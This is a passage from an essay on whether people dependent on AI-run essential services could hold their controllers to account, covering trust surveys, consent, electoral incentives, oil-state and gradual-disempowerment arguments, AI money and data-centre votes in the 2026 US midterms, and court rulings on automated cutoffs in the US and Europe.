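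An appeal helps only if the tribunal is independent. If the provider appoints the judges and can dismiss them, users who appeal are still asking the party that has power over them to reconsider. Whether real courts could do better is a separate question from what each theory requires.

The example makes the provider's case look stronger than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the provider never abuses its position. People living under the provider could not know this. To find out whether it treated patients better than doctors did, they would need published results and someone independent to check them. Even Raz's argument therefore gives people a reason to want a public rulebook and a right of appeal. If the provider did perform much better, they would also have a good reason to give it wide powers, as many countries do with central banks, but they could keep the right to take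 those powers back.

### Whether people want AI to decide for them

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* claims that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This seems to misdescribe the survey. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. People rated the two separately, so anyone who trusted both is counted in both figures. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives the sample as 1,052 people in 68 countries.

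When asked more directly whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, 37% of participants agreed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* attributes this opinion to "the global public", although most participants did not agree. In the 2025 surveys, 55% of participants trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies.

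The organisation's ninth survey, of 1,103 people in 69 countries, also asked what they wanted AI to do.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than elected representatives? | 36.6% agreed |
| How would you most like community decisions handled? | 49.7% wanted AI to help them understand the issues while they decided, 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, and 3.7% wanted an AI to |
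| If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it decide the rules everyone lives under? | 65.8% said never |
| On the same assumption, should it set a criminal sentence? | 70.6% said never |

The Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants online, and 67% were under 35, so the results do not represent any country's population. Few people wanted a human to decide for them either, so the resistance to handing over decisions was not specific to AI. But the answers show that people who think AI would make better decisions do not necessarily want it to make them.

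Other surveys had similar results. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in its 2025 Trust Survey that most people were sceptical about government agencies using AI. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that, in January 2019, a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven European countries said they would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. The countries and wording in that survey were too different from those in the later ones to show a trend.

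### Why a preference is not consent

Most people could tell a pollster that they preferred AI to politicians without consenting to rule by AI. Consent gives someone permission to do something they otherwise could not, and saying which of two options is better does not give that permission. A man may think his neighbour would be a better parent than he is without giving her custody of his children.

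Consent also requires people to know roughly what they are agreeing to. A question about "AI" leaves out who would control it, what it could decide and how anyone could stop it. Many people who trust a chatbot might refuse to be governed by the company behind it. They may trust the chatbot partly because they can ignore its advice, which they could not do if it ruled them.

Polls are also a poor way to obtain consent. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that ordinary polls record people's immediate reactions to a fixed set of answers. They think AI could be useful for summarising longer, more considered opinions, but argue that even these summaries should guide a society's decisions without binding them. And even if 37% of people did consent, the other 63% would not have. A majority may settle a question for everyone under a fair voting procedure,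 but that justification rests on democracy, which normally lets people change their minds at the next election.

Finally, consent means little from someone who has no reasonable way to refuse. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume argued that a poor man who cannot afford to leave his country does not consent to its government by staying. Hume compared him to someone carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. Patients who would lose their medical care if they rejected a provider's rule would be in much the same position, even if they told pollsters they were happy with the service.

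## What elections can check

Hume's passenger could reject the captain only by jumping into the sea. An election gives people a safer way to reject a ruler, so it should also restrain anyone who turns control of an essential service into political power. It can do this only under three conditions:

1. Voters can tell who is responsible for what happens to them.
2. They have a credible alternative to vote for.
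3. A government that loses actually gives up power.

### How dependence weakens each condition

In *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986), the political scientist John Ferejohn modelled officials who serve voters only when they have more to lose from being voted out than to gain from neglecting their duties. A simplified version shows how the three conditions work together. Suppose a controller wants a minister to drop an inquiry and offers her something she values at 20, while she values another term in office at 100. The numbers in the table are invented.

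| Situation | Chance that voters trace the decision to her | Rise in her chance of losing if they do | Chance that a losing government leaves | Expected cost to her of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 80% | 50 points | 100% | 40 |
| Responsibility is unclear | 50% | 50 points | 100% | 25 |
| The alternative is weak | 80% | 30 points | 100% | 24 |
| Enforcement is doubtful | 80% | 50 points | 90% | 36 |
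| All three problems at once | 50% | 30 points | 90% | 13.5 |

She refuses in the first four cases, because she would lose more than 20 by agreeing, and agrees in the last. Moderate damage to all the conditions together can therefore lead her to agree even when no single problem would.

Voters often misjudge who is responsible even without AI. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993) compared elections in 19 industrial democracies and found that voters punished governments for a bad economy mainly where it was clear who controlled policy. When AI runs a service, responsibility is harder to trace. If a claimant's benefits stop, the fault could lie with the minister, the agency, the software supplier or the company whose machines run the software. She can vote against the minister but not the supplier's owner, who will keep his position whoever wins. If a foreign government controls the service,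 she can't vote against any of the people who made the decision.

Dependence damages the second condition because a challenger may be unable to promise that the service will continue. Suppose a voter values the challenger's policies at 10 more than the incumbent's, and values an AI medical service at 100. If she thinks the challenger's victory would add more than a one-in-ten risk of losing the service, she does better to vote for the incumbent. Nobody has to threaten her, and the secret ballot doesn't help because the risk depends on who wins, regardless of whether anyone learns how she voted. A challenger can reduce this fear by lining up a second supplier before the campaign. But the challenger may find it easier to come to terms with the controller, for the same reason that a minister facing angry voters might. Voters could then choose between politicians but would have no say over the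 controller.

The third condition depends on people who can make it hard for a government to ignore an election. In September 2000, officials in Yugoslavia refused to accept that the opposition candidate had beaten President Slobodan Milošević outright. Miners at Kolubara, whose coal fuelled about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike, and police who came to break the strike gave way to crowds of supporters. Milošević conceded in early October, after protesters stormed the parliament. The miners were part of a much larger movement, but he needed their work and police willing to break the strike. If machines had dug the coal and guarded the mine, the miners and police would have put less pressure on him by refusing.

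### Why rulers need the people they rule

Some writers argue that democracy lasts because of this kind of need. In *The AI curse*, Holmes, a law professor at New York University, writes that workers, women and soldiers won their rights by making it dangerous to exclude them, and that the powerful honoured those rights partly because they could not prosper alone. States that wanted mass armies needed recruits and taxes. Rich people in industrial cities paid for sewers because they could catch diseases from the poor. Holmes thinks AI could weaken this bargain by making elites less dependent on everyone else, even if it makes no one useless.

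In Emerson's terms, citizens and their rulers depend on each other. The danger is that citizens' dependence might grow while their rulers' shrinks. People would need whoever controls essential services for medicine and payments, but the controller would no longer need their work, taxes or military service.

Researchers first developed this argument to explain oil states. Hossein Mahdavy (1970), writing about Iran, used the term "rentier state" for a country that regularly receives large payments from abroad, such as oil revenue. In *The Rentier State* (1987), edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, Beblawi added that only a few people produce this income and that the government receives most of it. Luciani distinguished states that rely on taxing domestic production from "allocation states", which get more than 40% of their revenue from oil or other foreign sources and mainly decide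 how to spend it. An allocation state has less need to bargain with taxpayers. A strike that cuts taxes on ordinary work and spending by a tenth costs a government 8% of its revenue if those taxes provide 80% of the total, but 2% if they provide 20%.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect that once AI can do most valuable work more cheaply than people, companies and governments will get their income from AI and have little reason to invest in people's schooling, health or prosperity. This goes further than the oil argument, because an oil state still needs people for almost everything except revenue.

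| What the ruler needs | Industrial country | Oil state | Country where AI does most work (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Taxes on most people's wages and spending | Mainly oil income | Mainly taxes on a few AI companies |
| Work | Most adults | Few people in the oil fields, but many in hospitals, schools and offices | Few people |
| Force | Soldiers and police | Soldiers and police | Mostly machines, and the people who maintain them |

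*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence society explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies and states don't work without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy largely consists of people producing things for one another. If AI replaces their work, people lose their implicit influence and much of the money and bargaining power behind their votes and purchases. Losses in one area also speed up losses in others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on politics. People might at first grow richer while their share of economic power falls. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

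Kulveit and colleagues think companies that insist on human oversight would lose to competitors that don't, until even the owners had handed most decisions to AI systems. This could happen without anyone seizing power or a small group taking control. The argument therefore supports only part of the claim about unaccountable controllers, because it explains how citizens could lose their control over rulers but not why a particular company or president would gain the power citizens lost. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

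The weakest point in all these arguments is the assumption that votes count for little unless voters have something else to withhold. Retired people do little paid work and rarely fight in wars, yet rich democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because retired people vote. India has held competitive elections for most of its history since independence, although only a small minority of its people pay income tax. A forum post, *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, argues that strikes and mass armies gave citizens unusual leverage, but accepts that there is no agreed theory of what caused democracy. However, pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, so their example shows that democracies can look after people they don't need for work, but not what would happen if democracies needed hardly anyone.

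### What oil shows

Oil states provide the best available test, because their governments stopped depending on taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income and religion. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax little and spend generously, which reduces the demand for representation. They can also afford larger security forces. Finally, oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs that often help them organise.

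Comparing countries is a seriously limited way to isolate oil's effect, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil, and a researcher can't adjust for everything. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. If oil damages democracy, a country should become less democratic, or fall behind similar countries, as its oil income grows. They found no such effect over the long run, and some signs of a small benefit.

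In their reply, *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross used the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change over time. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry as prices rose sharply. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth made transitions to democracy less likely after these changes, but not before.

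| Study | What it compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ross (2001) | 113 countries, 1971–1997 | More reliance on oil exports went with less democracy |
| Haber and Menaldo (2011) | Each country with its own past, over the long run | Oil did not promote dictatorship |
| Andersen and Ross (2014) | Haber and Menaldo's data, before and after the changes of the 1970s | Oil hindered transitions to democracy only afterwards |

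The reply explains much of the disagreement, since decades in which governments got little of the money could hide a later effect. Researchers who divide a period after seeing the data can mistake chance for a real change, but here there is a good historical reason for the division. The finding is that dictators with oil money are harder to replace. It doesn't show that a democracy that finds oil will become a dictatorship.

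Norway is the usual example of a democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. It had a constitution from 1814, governments that answered to parliament from 1884, and votes for women on the same terms as men from 1913. When companies discovered its first large oil field in 1969, voters and a free press could already punish a government that stole or squandered the money. The state now takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and puts its oil income into a fund. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that limits spending from the fund to roughly its expected return.

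Norway's institutions predated its oil, which may well have made the difference, but the country had another advantage. Its people still pay high taxes on wages and spending, and its government still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers. Norway shows that democracy can survive a large new source of revenue, but not that it can survive when the government has almost no other reason to need its citizens. In Venezuela, holding elections before the oil boom of the 1970s was not enough to protect democracy. The country began four decades of competitive elections in 1958, but its democracy broke down after 1998. By then, years of falling living standards had discredited the old parties, and high oil prices later helped Hugo Chávez consolidate his power.

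If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the money is crucial. Most AI profits currently go to private companies, as most oil profits did before the 1970s, so few governments could yet live off AI in the way Luciani described. Higher taxes on AI companies could change this. Holmes recommends public claims on the gains from automation, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state living mainly on taxes from AI would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Norway's example suggests that a country could make such claims without losing that incentive by deciding who controls the money, under rules voters can enforce, before most of it arrives.

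### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Americans voted for Congress and many state governors on 3 November 2026. The AI industry was not yet rich enough, or hard enough to replace, for the election to test the argument about one-sided dependence. But the election does show how much political power the industry's money could buy.

Two networks of super PACs (campaign funds that may spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates) fought over AI regulation. Both had backing from AI companies or their leaders, so the contest was partly between industry rivals. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with details of aims and donors from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

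| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

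Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Shortly before the election, The Intercept's analysis of federal records found that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, HR NEWS, 2026).

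Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, which the industry's opponents of regulation could claim as a victory, but Stan reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The fight also cost the network a planned donation. NDTV Profit reports that many OpenAI employees objected and Brockman dropped plans to give a further $25 million.

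In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Elon Musk spent at least $445 million, far more than either network. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts his spending in Texas alone at about $224 million, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there.

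Even candidates who won with the industry's money did not always do what it wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. The Argentine businessman had the same problem when his mayor proved too independent. Money did not protect the industry from voters in these elections, though it may still have bought access to members of Congress, where an opponent of regulation only has to stop a bill.

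### Local votes on data centres

Voters also decided directly whether companies could build data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 local measures in ten states. Supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Other counts give them 40 wins out of 41. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on four city council decisions to rezone land for a data centre, and about 80% voted to overturn them.

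Activists influenced these votes more than money did. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. That estimate comes from one side of the dispute, but the companies lost almost everywhere whether or not it is accurate.

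Most of the towns that voted were places where people had already organised against a data centre, so 73% is not an estimate of national opinion. However, national surveys also show opposition. In August 2026, University of Massachusetts researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, The Conversation, 2026).

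### Whether anger changed any race

Democrats took control of both houses of Congress and won governorships in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Many of them had campaigned against data centres. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and that Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Critics of the industry therefore also had plenty of money, although the advertisements covered other subjects too.

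It is much less certain whether this changed who won. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. But people who name an issue as important may have already chosen their party. In *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (Heath), the political scientist David Damore says that the Nevada voters who called data centres crucial probably leaned towards the Democrats anyway.

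Comparing places gives better evidence. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,540 counties in 16 states by Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI safety. Counties with large data centres moved 2.2 percentage points further towards the Democrats than other counties in the same states. In strongly Republican counties where companies had only proposed a data centre, the gap was 1.1 points after the group adjusted for past voting, population and race. In strongly Republican counties that already had one, Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1% while Democratic totals barely changed, so some Republicans may have stayed at home instead of switching parties. The group, which has an interest in the result, warned that its analysis did not prove that data centres caused the shifts.

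Other local results suggest that people separated their views on data centres from their choice of party. In Boulder City, Nevada, nearly 71% of voters refused to allow data centres on city land. Heath reports that the city's voters also re-elected a mayor who had been open to one, and gave the Republican governor a slightly larger share of the vote than in 2022, although his support fell by about 5 points across the county. An analysis by the news site Heatmap found that communities fighting data centres mostly voted for the same parties as before.

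The most plausible case of a changed result is New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, where a developer had called the support of the Republican congressman, Jeff Van Drew, "critical" to a new data centre. Van Drew won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* reports that the winner, Zack Mullock, did best in the county with the data centre, but that he wasn't sure how much the issue had helped him. Voters most often asked him whether he would be a decent human being. If the data centre had only the average effect that Humans First found, and only in one part of the district, it probably didn't decide a race won by three points. But the local dispute was unusually bitter, so the effect could have been larger.

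Other causes clearly affected the results. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of a president's party. Lundry calls it an election about affordability in which data centres were the part that voters could see. There is even less evidence that fears about jobs affected the vote. Campaigners said that data centres stood for people's fear of losing their work to AI, but neither the exit poll nor the comparison of counties separated that fear from anger about electricity bills. Data centres may have decided some close races, but this evidence is not enough to identify any of them with confidence.

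### What voters could reach

An election can restrain politicians without replacing them, if they change course because they fear losing. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but announced during the campaign that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost, to an opponent who said it was a pause "in name only". In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won. According to a count cited by ABC News, 32 of 34 winning governors supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. These changes are better evidence of the power of elections than any single result, though promises made during a campaign may not be kept afterwards.

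Data centres suited the three conditions unusually well. People could see the building and knew which council had approved it. The alternative was to leave the land as it was. Most of the measures had legal force, although Lundry counts ten that were only advisory. The companies also needed the town's land, water and permission, and Holmes considers local permission one of the last sources of leverage citizens have over the industry. He warns that the federal government could remove that leverage by overriding local planning decisions or taking land compulsorily. Voters would then have to win nationally, where a data centre is one issue among dozens.

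Most residents also lose very little by refusing a data centre. Wilmington's voters could still use the same chatbot, because it runs on computers elsewhere. The one place that voted against restrictions, Harwood in North Dakota, already had a project under way. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports that local leaders argued that restrictions would reduce the town's revenue. This might be a small example of dependence weakening voters' resistance, but only 430 people voted, and the measure concerned reviews and hearings for large industrial projects in general. None of the 47 measures tested whether voters would do something much harder, such as break with the company whose AI system ran the local hospital when nobody could say what would replace it.

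## What courts can do

One person can sue, whereas changing anything by voting takes thousands of people who agree. A judge can order an agency to resume a claimant's payments even if most of the town wants them to stop. Whether a judge will do so depends on who cut off the service, why they did it and how they decided.

### Who cut off the service?

In the late 1960s New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after seven days' notice. The family could object in writing, but could appear before an independent official only after the money had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that this denied recipients due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution requires before government takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Before stopping payments, the city had to let recipients speak for themselves and question the witnesses against them.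 An impartial official then had to give reasons for the decision.

The Court based its ruling on how badly recipients needed the money. A contractor who loses government work can usually support himself in other ways during the dispute, but a welfare recipient may have nothing, and the Court pointed out that looking for food leaves her less able to challenge the agency. The city objected that it could not recover money paid to people who turned out to be ineligible. The Court agreed but thought the recipient's need outweighed this cost.

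In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a hearing, partly because people did not have to be poor to receive them. Judges now decide what procedure is required by weighing the harm to the person, the chance of a mistake, how much a better procedure would reduce that chance, and the burden on the government.

The US Supreme Court applied this test to electricity in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). Willie and Mary Craft had bought a house with two sets of meters and were getting two bills a month from Memphis's city-owned utility. The utility cut them off five times in about a year, and Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices without learning who could correct the mistake. The Court ruled that before cutting off service, the utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them meet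 an employee who could correct it. The Court considered mistakes fairly likely because the utility had to rely on computers.

In 1971 Metropolitan Edison, a private company, cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in York, Pennsylvania, saying that she had not paid and had tampered with her meter. The constitutional guarantee of due process she relied on restricts only the states, so she had to show that the cutoff was "state action". In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co* (1974), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices decided that it was not, even though the state regulated the company heavily and the company had a partial monopoly. The guarantee therefore did not protect her.

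| Case | Who cut off the service | What the Constitution required |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* (1970) | A city welfare department | A hearing before payments stopped |
| *Jackson* (1974) | A private electricity company | Nothing |
| *Memphis Light* (1978) | A city-owned utility | Notice of how to complain, and a meeting with someone who could correct the bill |

American judges treat a private company's decision as the state's mainly in three situations:

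- The company does something that traditionally only governments did, such as running an election. Supplying electricity did not count, because Pennsylvania had never made it the state's job.
- The government ordered the decision or pushed the company into it. Permission is not enough.
- The government and the company are so closely involved that they are effectively partners, like a restaurant renting space in a state-owned car park.

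A private AI provider would almost certainly win with the same argument as Metropolitan Edison. Companies have always supplied AI services, and under *Jackson* it does not matter that a service is essential or that customers have nowhere else to go. These conditions create dependence, but they give an American user no constitutional rights against the company. She has only her contract, which the company wrote, and whatever protection a statute gives her.

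She is in a stronger position if a benefits agency uses the company's AI to refuse her claim, because the agency still owes her due process. Hiring a contractor does not necessarily remove that duty. In 1988 the Court ruled that the Constitution applied to a private doctor whom a state paid to treat its prisoners. But public funding alone does not bind a private organization to the Constitution. The Court had earlier refused to apply it when a private school that got nearly all its money from public funds dismissed its staff.

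The dissenting judges in *Jackson* foresaw the political danger. In extracts printed in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that the majority's reasoning would also protect a company that refused to serve Black people, welfare recipients or any other group it disliked. He saw no value in protecting the freedom of choice of the only electricity company in town. Justice William Douglas thought the Court should have considered the monopoly, the regulation and the need for electricity together instead of dismissing them one at a time. Their approach fit the direction of earlier rulings, which, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co*, had treated more and more private conduct as state action until this case halted the trend. A later Court could revive that trend, but *Jackson* has been the law for more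 than fifty years.

### Why did they cut it off?

The US Constitution limits patronage by governments. In 1970 Richard Elrod, a Democrat, became sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, and his office dismissed Republican employees who had no backing from the Democratic Party. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a government could not dismiss ordinary employees for their party loyalties. Officials may still choose loyal people to make policy, because voters elected those officials to carry out a programme.

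In 1996 the Court extended this protection to contractors. The city of Northlake, Illinois, had stopped using a towing company whose owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported his opponent. The same reasoning would help an AI supplier that lost a government contract for supporting an official's opponent.

Under a related rule, a government can't withhold a benefit because someone exercised a constitutional right, even if it has no duty to provide that benefit. The US Supreme Court cited two examples in *Goldberg*. California lost a case over refusing a tax exemption to veterans who would not swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. South Carolina lost another over refusing unemployment pay to a woman whose religion forbade her to work on Saturdays.

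Under this rule, a president could not take an AI medical service away from people for signing a petition, even if no law had entitled them to it. The government can still decide what it pays for. A state could offer an AI tutor that taught only the official curriculum, but could not deny it to the children of the governor's critics.

A government that gets a private company to punish its critics may also be breaking the law. The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, claimed that a New York financial regulator had pressed banks and insurers to stop dealing with it because of its views. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to go ahead, because officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. But in 2025 an appeals court ruled that the regulator did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she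 acted.

If the company acts on its own, the best precedent for the user is *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the town of Chickasaw, including the pavement where Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature. Police arrested her for trespassing. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction because Chickasaw worked like any other town and its residents needed uncensored information as much as anyone else.

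Someone banned from an AI service that millions of people use to find information and talk to one another might compare the service to Chickasaw. But *Marsh* now seems to cover little except a private owner who does all the work of a town government. An AI provider would not be doing that even if it ran a hospital's software and a city's payments. The Supreme Court extended *Marsh* to a shopping centre in 1968, retreated in 1972 and abandoned the extension in 1976. In 2019 it ruled that a private company running public-access television channels in Manhattan did not have to respect free speech rights, and a federal appeals court said the same of YouTube in 2020.

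### How did they decide?

A person cut off from an essential service may never learn who wanted this or why, but she can still challenge the procedure. In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI combined official records, such as those on work, taxes, debts and housing, to flag people for possible fraud investigations. Civil liberties groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

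The court reasoned as follows:

1. Preventing welfare fraud is a legitimate and important aim.
2. A government that uses new technology for this purpose has a special responsibility to balance its benefits against people's privacy.
3. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and did not tell people that the system had flagged them. Neither they nor the court could check whether it worked properly.
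4. Officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, so it might have linked poverty or a migrant background with fraud without anyone being able to tell.
5. The law therefore lacked the safeguards needed to justify such a large intrusion.

The court did not find that SyRI had wrongly accused any particular person. The government said the system used a simple model that did not learn from data, but it kept the details secret, so the judges could not confirm this and counted that against the government. This reasoning helps people who can't prove that a machine treated them unfairly because nobody will show them how it works. The court did not forbid automated fraud detection, and the government did not appeal.

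A Spanish court went further and ordered the government to publish its software. Electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for a discount. Civio, a non-profit organisation, said in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) that it had shown that the program refused people who were entitled to the discount. The government released technical specifications and test results but withheld the source code. Lower courts had agreed that publication would infringe intellectual property and help hackers reach tax records or data on victims of domestic violence. They also considered BOSCO only a tool, since a customer could still challenge the final decision.

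Spain's Supreme Court disagreed in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the court said that software affecting people's rights had to be transparent, and that a government could not automatically avoid this requirement by citing security or intellectual property. BOSCO applies fixed rules, so an expert can compare its code with the law. The code of a system that learns from data may reveal little about why it refused someone, so that person's lawyers would also need to test the trained model.

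In May 2026, a US federal judge ruled that grant cuts made with the help of ChatGPT were unconstitutional. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had set up, had chosen which grants the National Endowment for the Humanities would cancel. ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* puts the number at more than 1,400. SDNY Blog reports that the officials gave ChatGPT cursory descriptions of projects and relied on it heavily to explain how the projects involved diversity, equity and inclusion. Judge Colleen McMahon called the result "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination", according to The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026). She also found that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants.

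Using a chatbot did not protect the officials, but the cancellations would have been illegal on both grounds even if clerks had searched for the same ideas by hand. The grants paid for research and cultural projects, so the ruling was not about an essential service.

In January 2025, South Africa's High Court declared automated income checks for a social grant unconstitutional. The grant pays about $23 a month to people with almost no income. Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* that rules introduced in 2022 allowed only online applications, and software checked applicants' incomes against their bank accounts and government records. Appeals were also online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million when the grant began to 5.6 million in 2022, though the rules on who qualified had also become stricter.

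A British case shows that the principle in *Goldberg* can apply without a written constitution. Officials paid a tenant's entire housing benefit to his landlord, along with some of his other benefits, to cover arrears. Inside Housing's *DWP’s direct payments to landlords from Universal Credit ‘unlawful’, High Court rules* reports that he was disputing the rent, but the officials did not ask him before acting. A review afterwards could take 50 days or more. The High Court found the decision procedurally unfair because the tenant had no chance to object first.

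### Private companies under European law

A user cut off by a private company usually has a better case in Europe than in the United States. The European Convention binds governments, but it can require them to protect people from private companies. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a shopping centre would not let campaigners collect signatures there. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the campaigners because they could campaign elsewhere. It added that a government might have to step in if a private owner left people with no effective way to speak, and gave a company town as an example.

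German courts apply constitutional rights more directly in some private disputes. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court said a football club could not bar someone from matches open to the public without an objective reason, although it upheld the ban in that case. In May 2019, four days before a European Parliament election, it ordered Facebook to restore the page of a small far-right party until the vote. The judges thought wrongly blocking the page during an election would do more harm than wrongly restoring it for a few days. They left open whether Facebook had a lasting duty to serve the party.

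The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies to companies as well as governments. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes a large fine for an online platform that closed people's accounts, without human review, when software suspected fraud or customers gave them low ratings. The closures cost these people income. The platform could still appeal the fine.

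In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how her data had led to the result. The explanation had to be one she could understand, so a complex formula was not enough. If the credit agency claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator had to examine the information and decide what to disclose.

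| What happened to the user | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| An agency stopped an essential benefit without hearing her | She can usually claim due process | She can usually rely on national law, and sometimes on European law |
| A company closed her account for her politics | She usually has no constitutional claim | It depends on the country and the company's position |
| A company's software closed her account with nobody checking | She usually has only her contract | She may be entitled to a human review |
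| A company won't explain an automated refusal | It depends on the service, though lenders have to give reasons | She may be entitled to an explanation |

A company can satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR by having a real person review the case, and it may still refuse to serve the user. The EU's AI Act will add requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, but *National Law Review* notes that many of them won't apply until December 2027.

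### How long a case takes

A right to a service is worth much less if the user has to wait years for a ruling.

| Case | Began | Decided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American humanities grants | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months |
| South African grant | July 2023 | January 2025 | 18 months |
| SyRI | March 2018 | February 2020 | 23 months |
| BOSCO | November 2018 | September 2025 | Almost 7 years |

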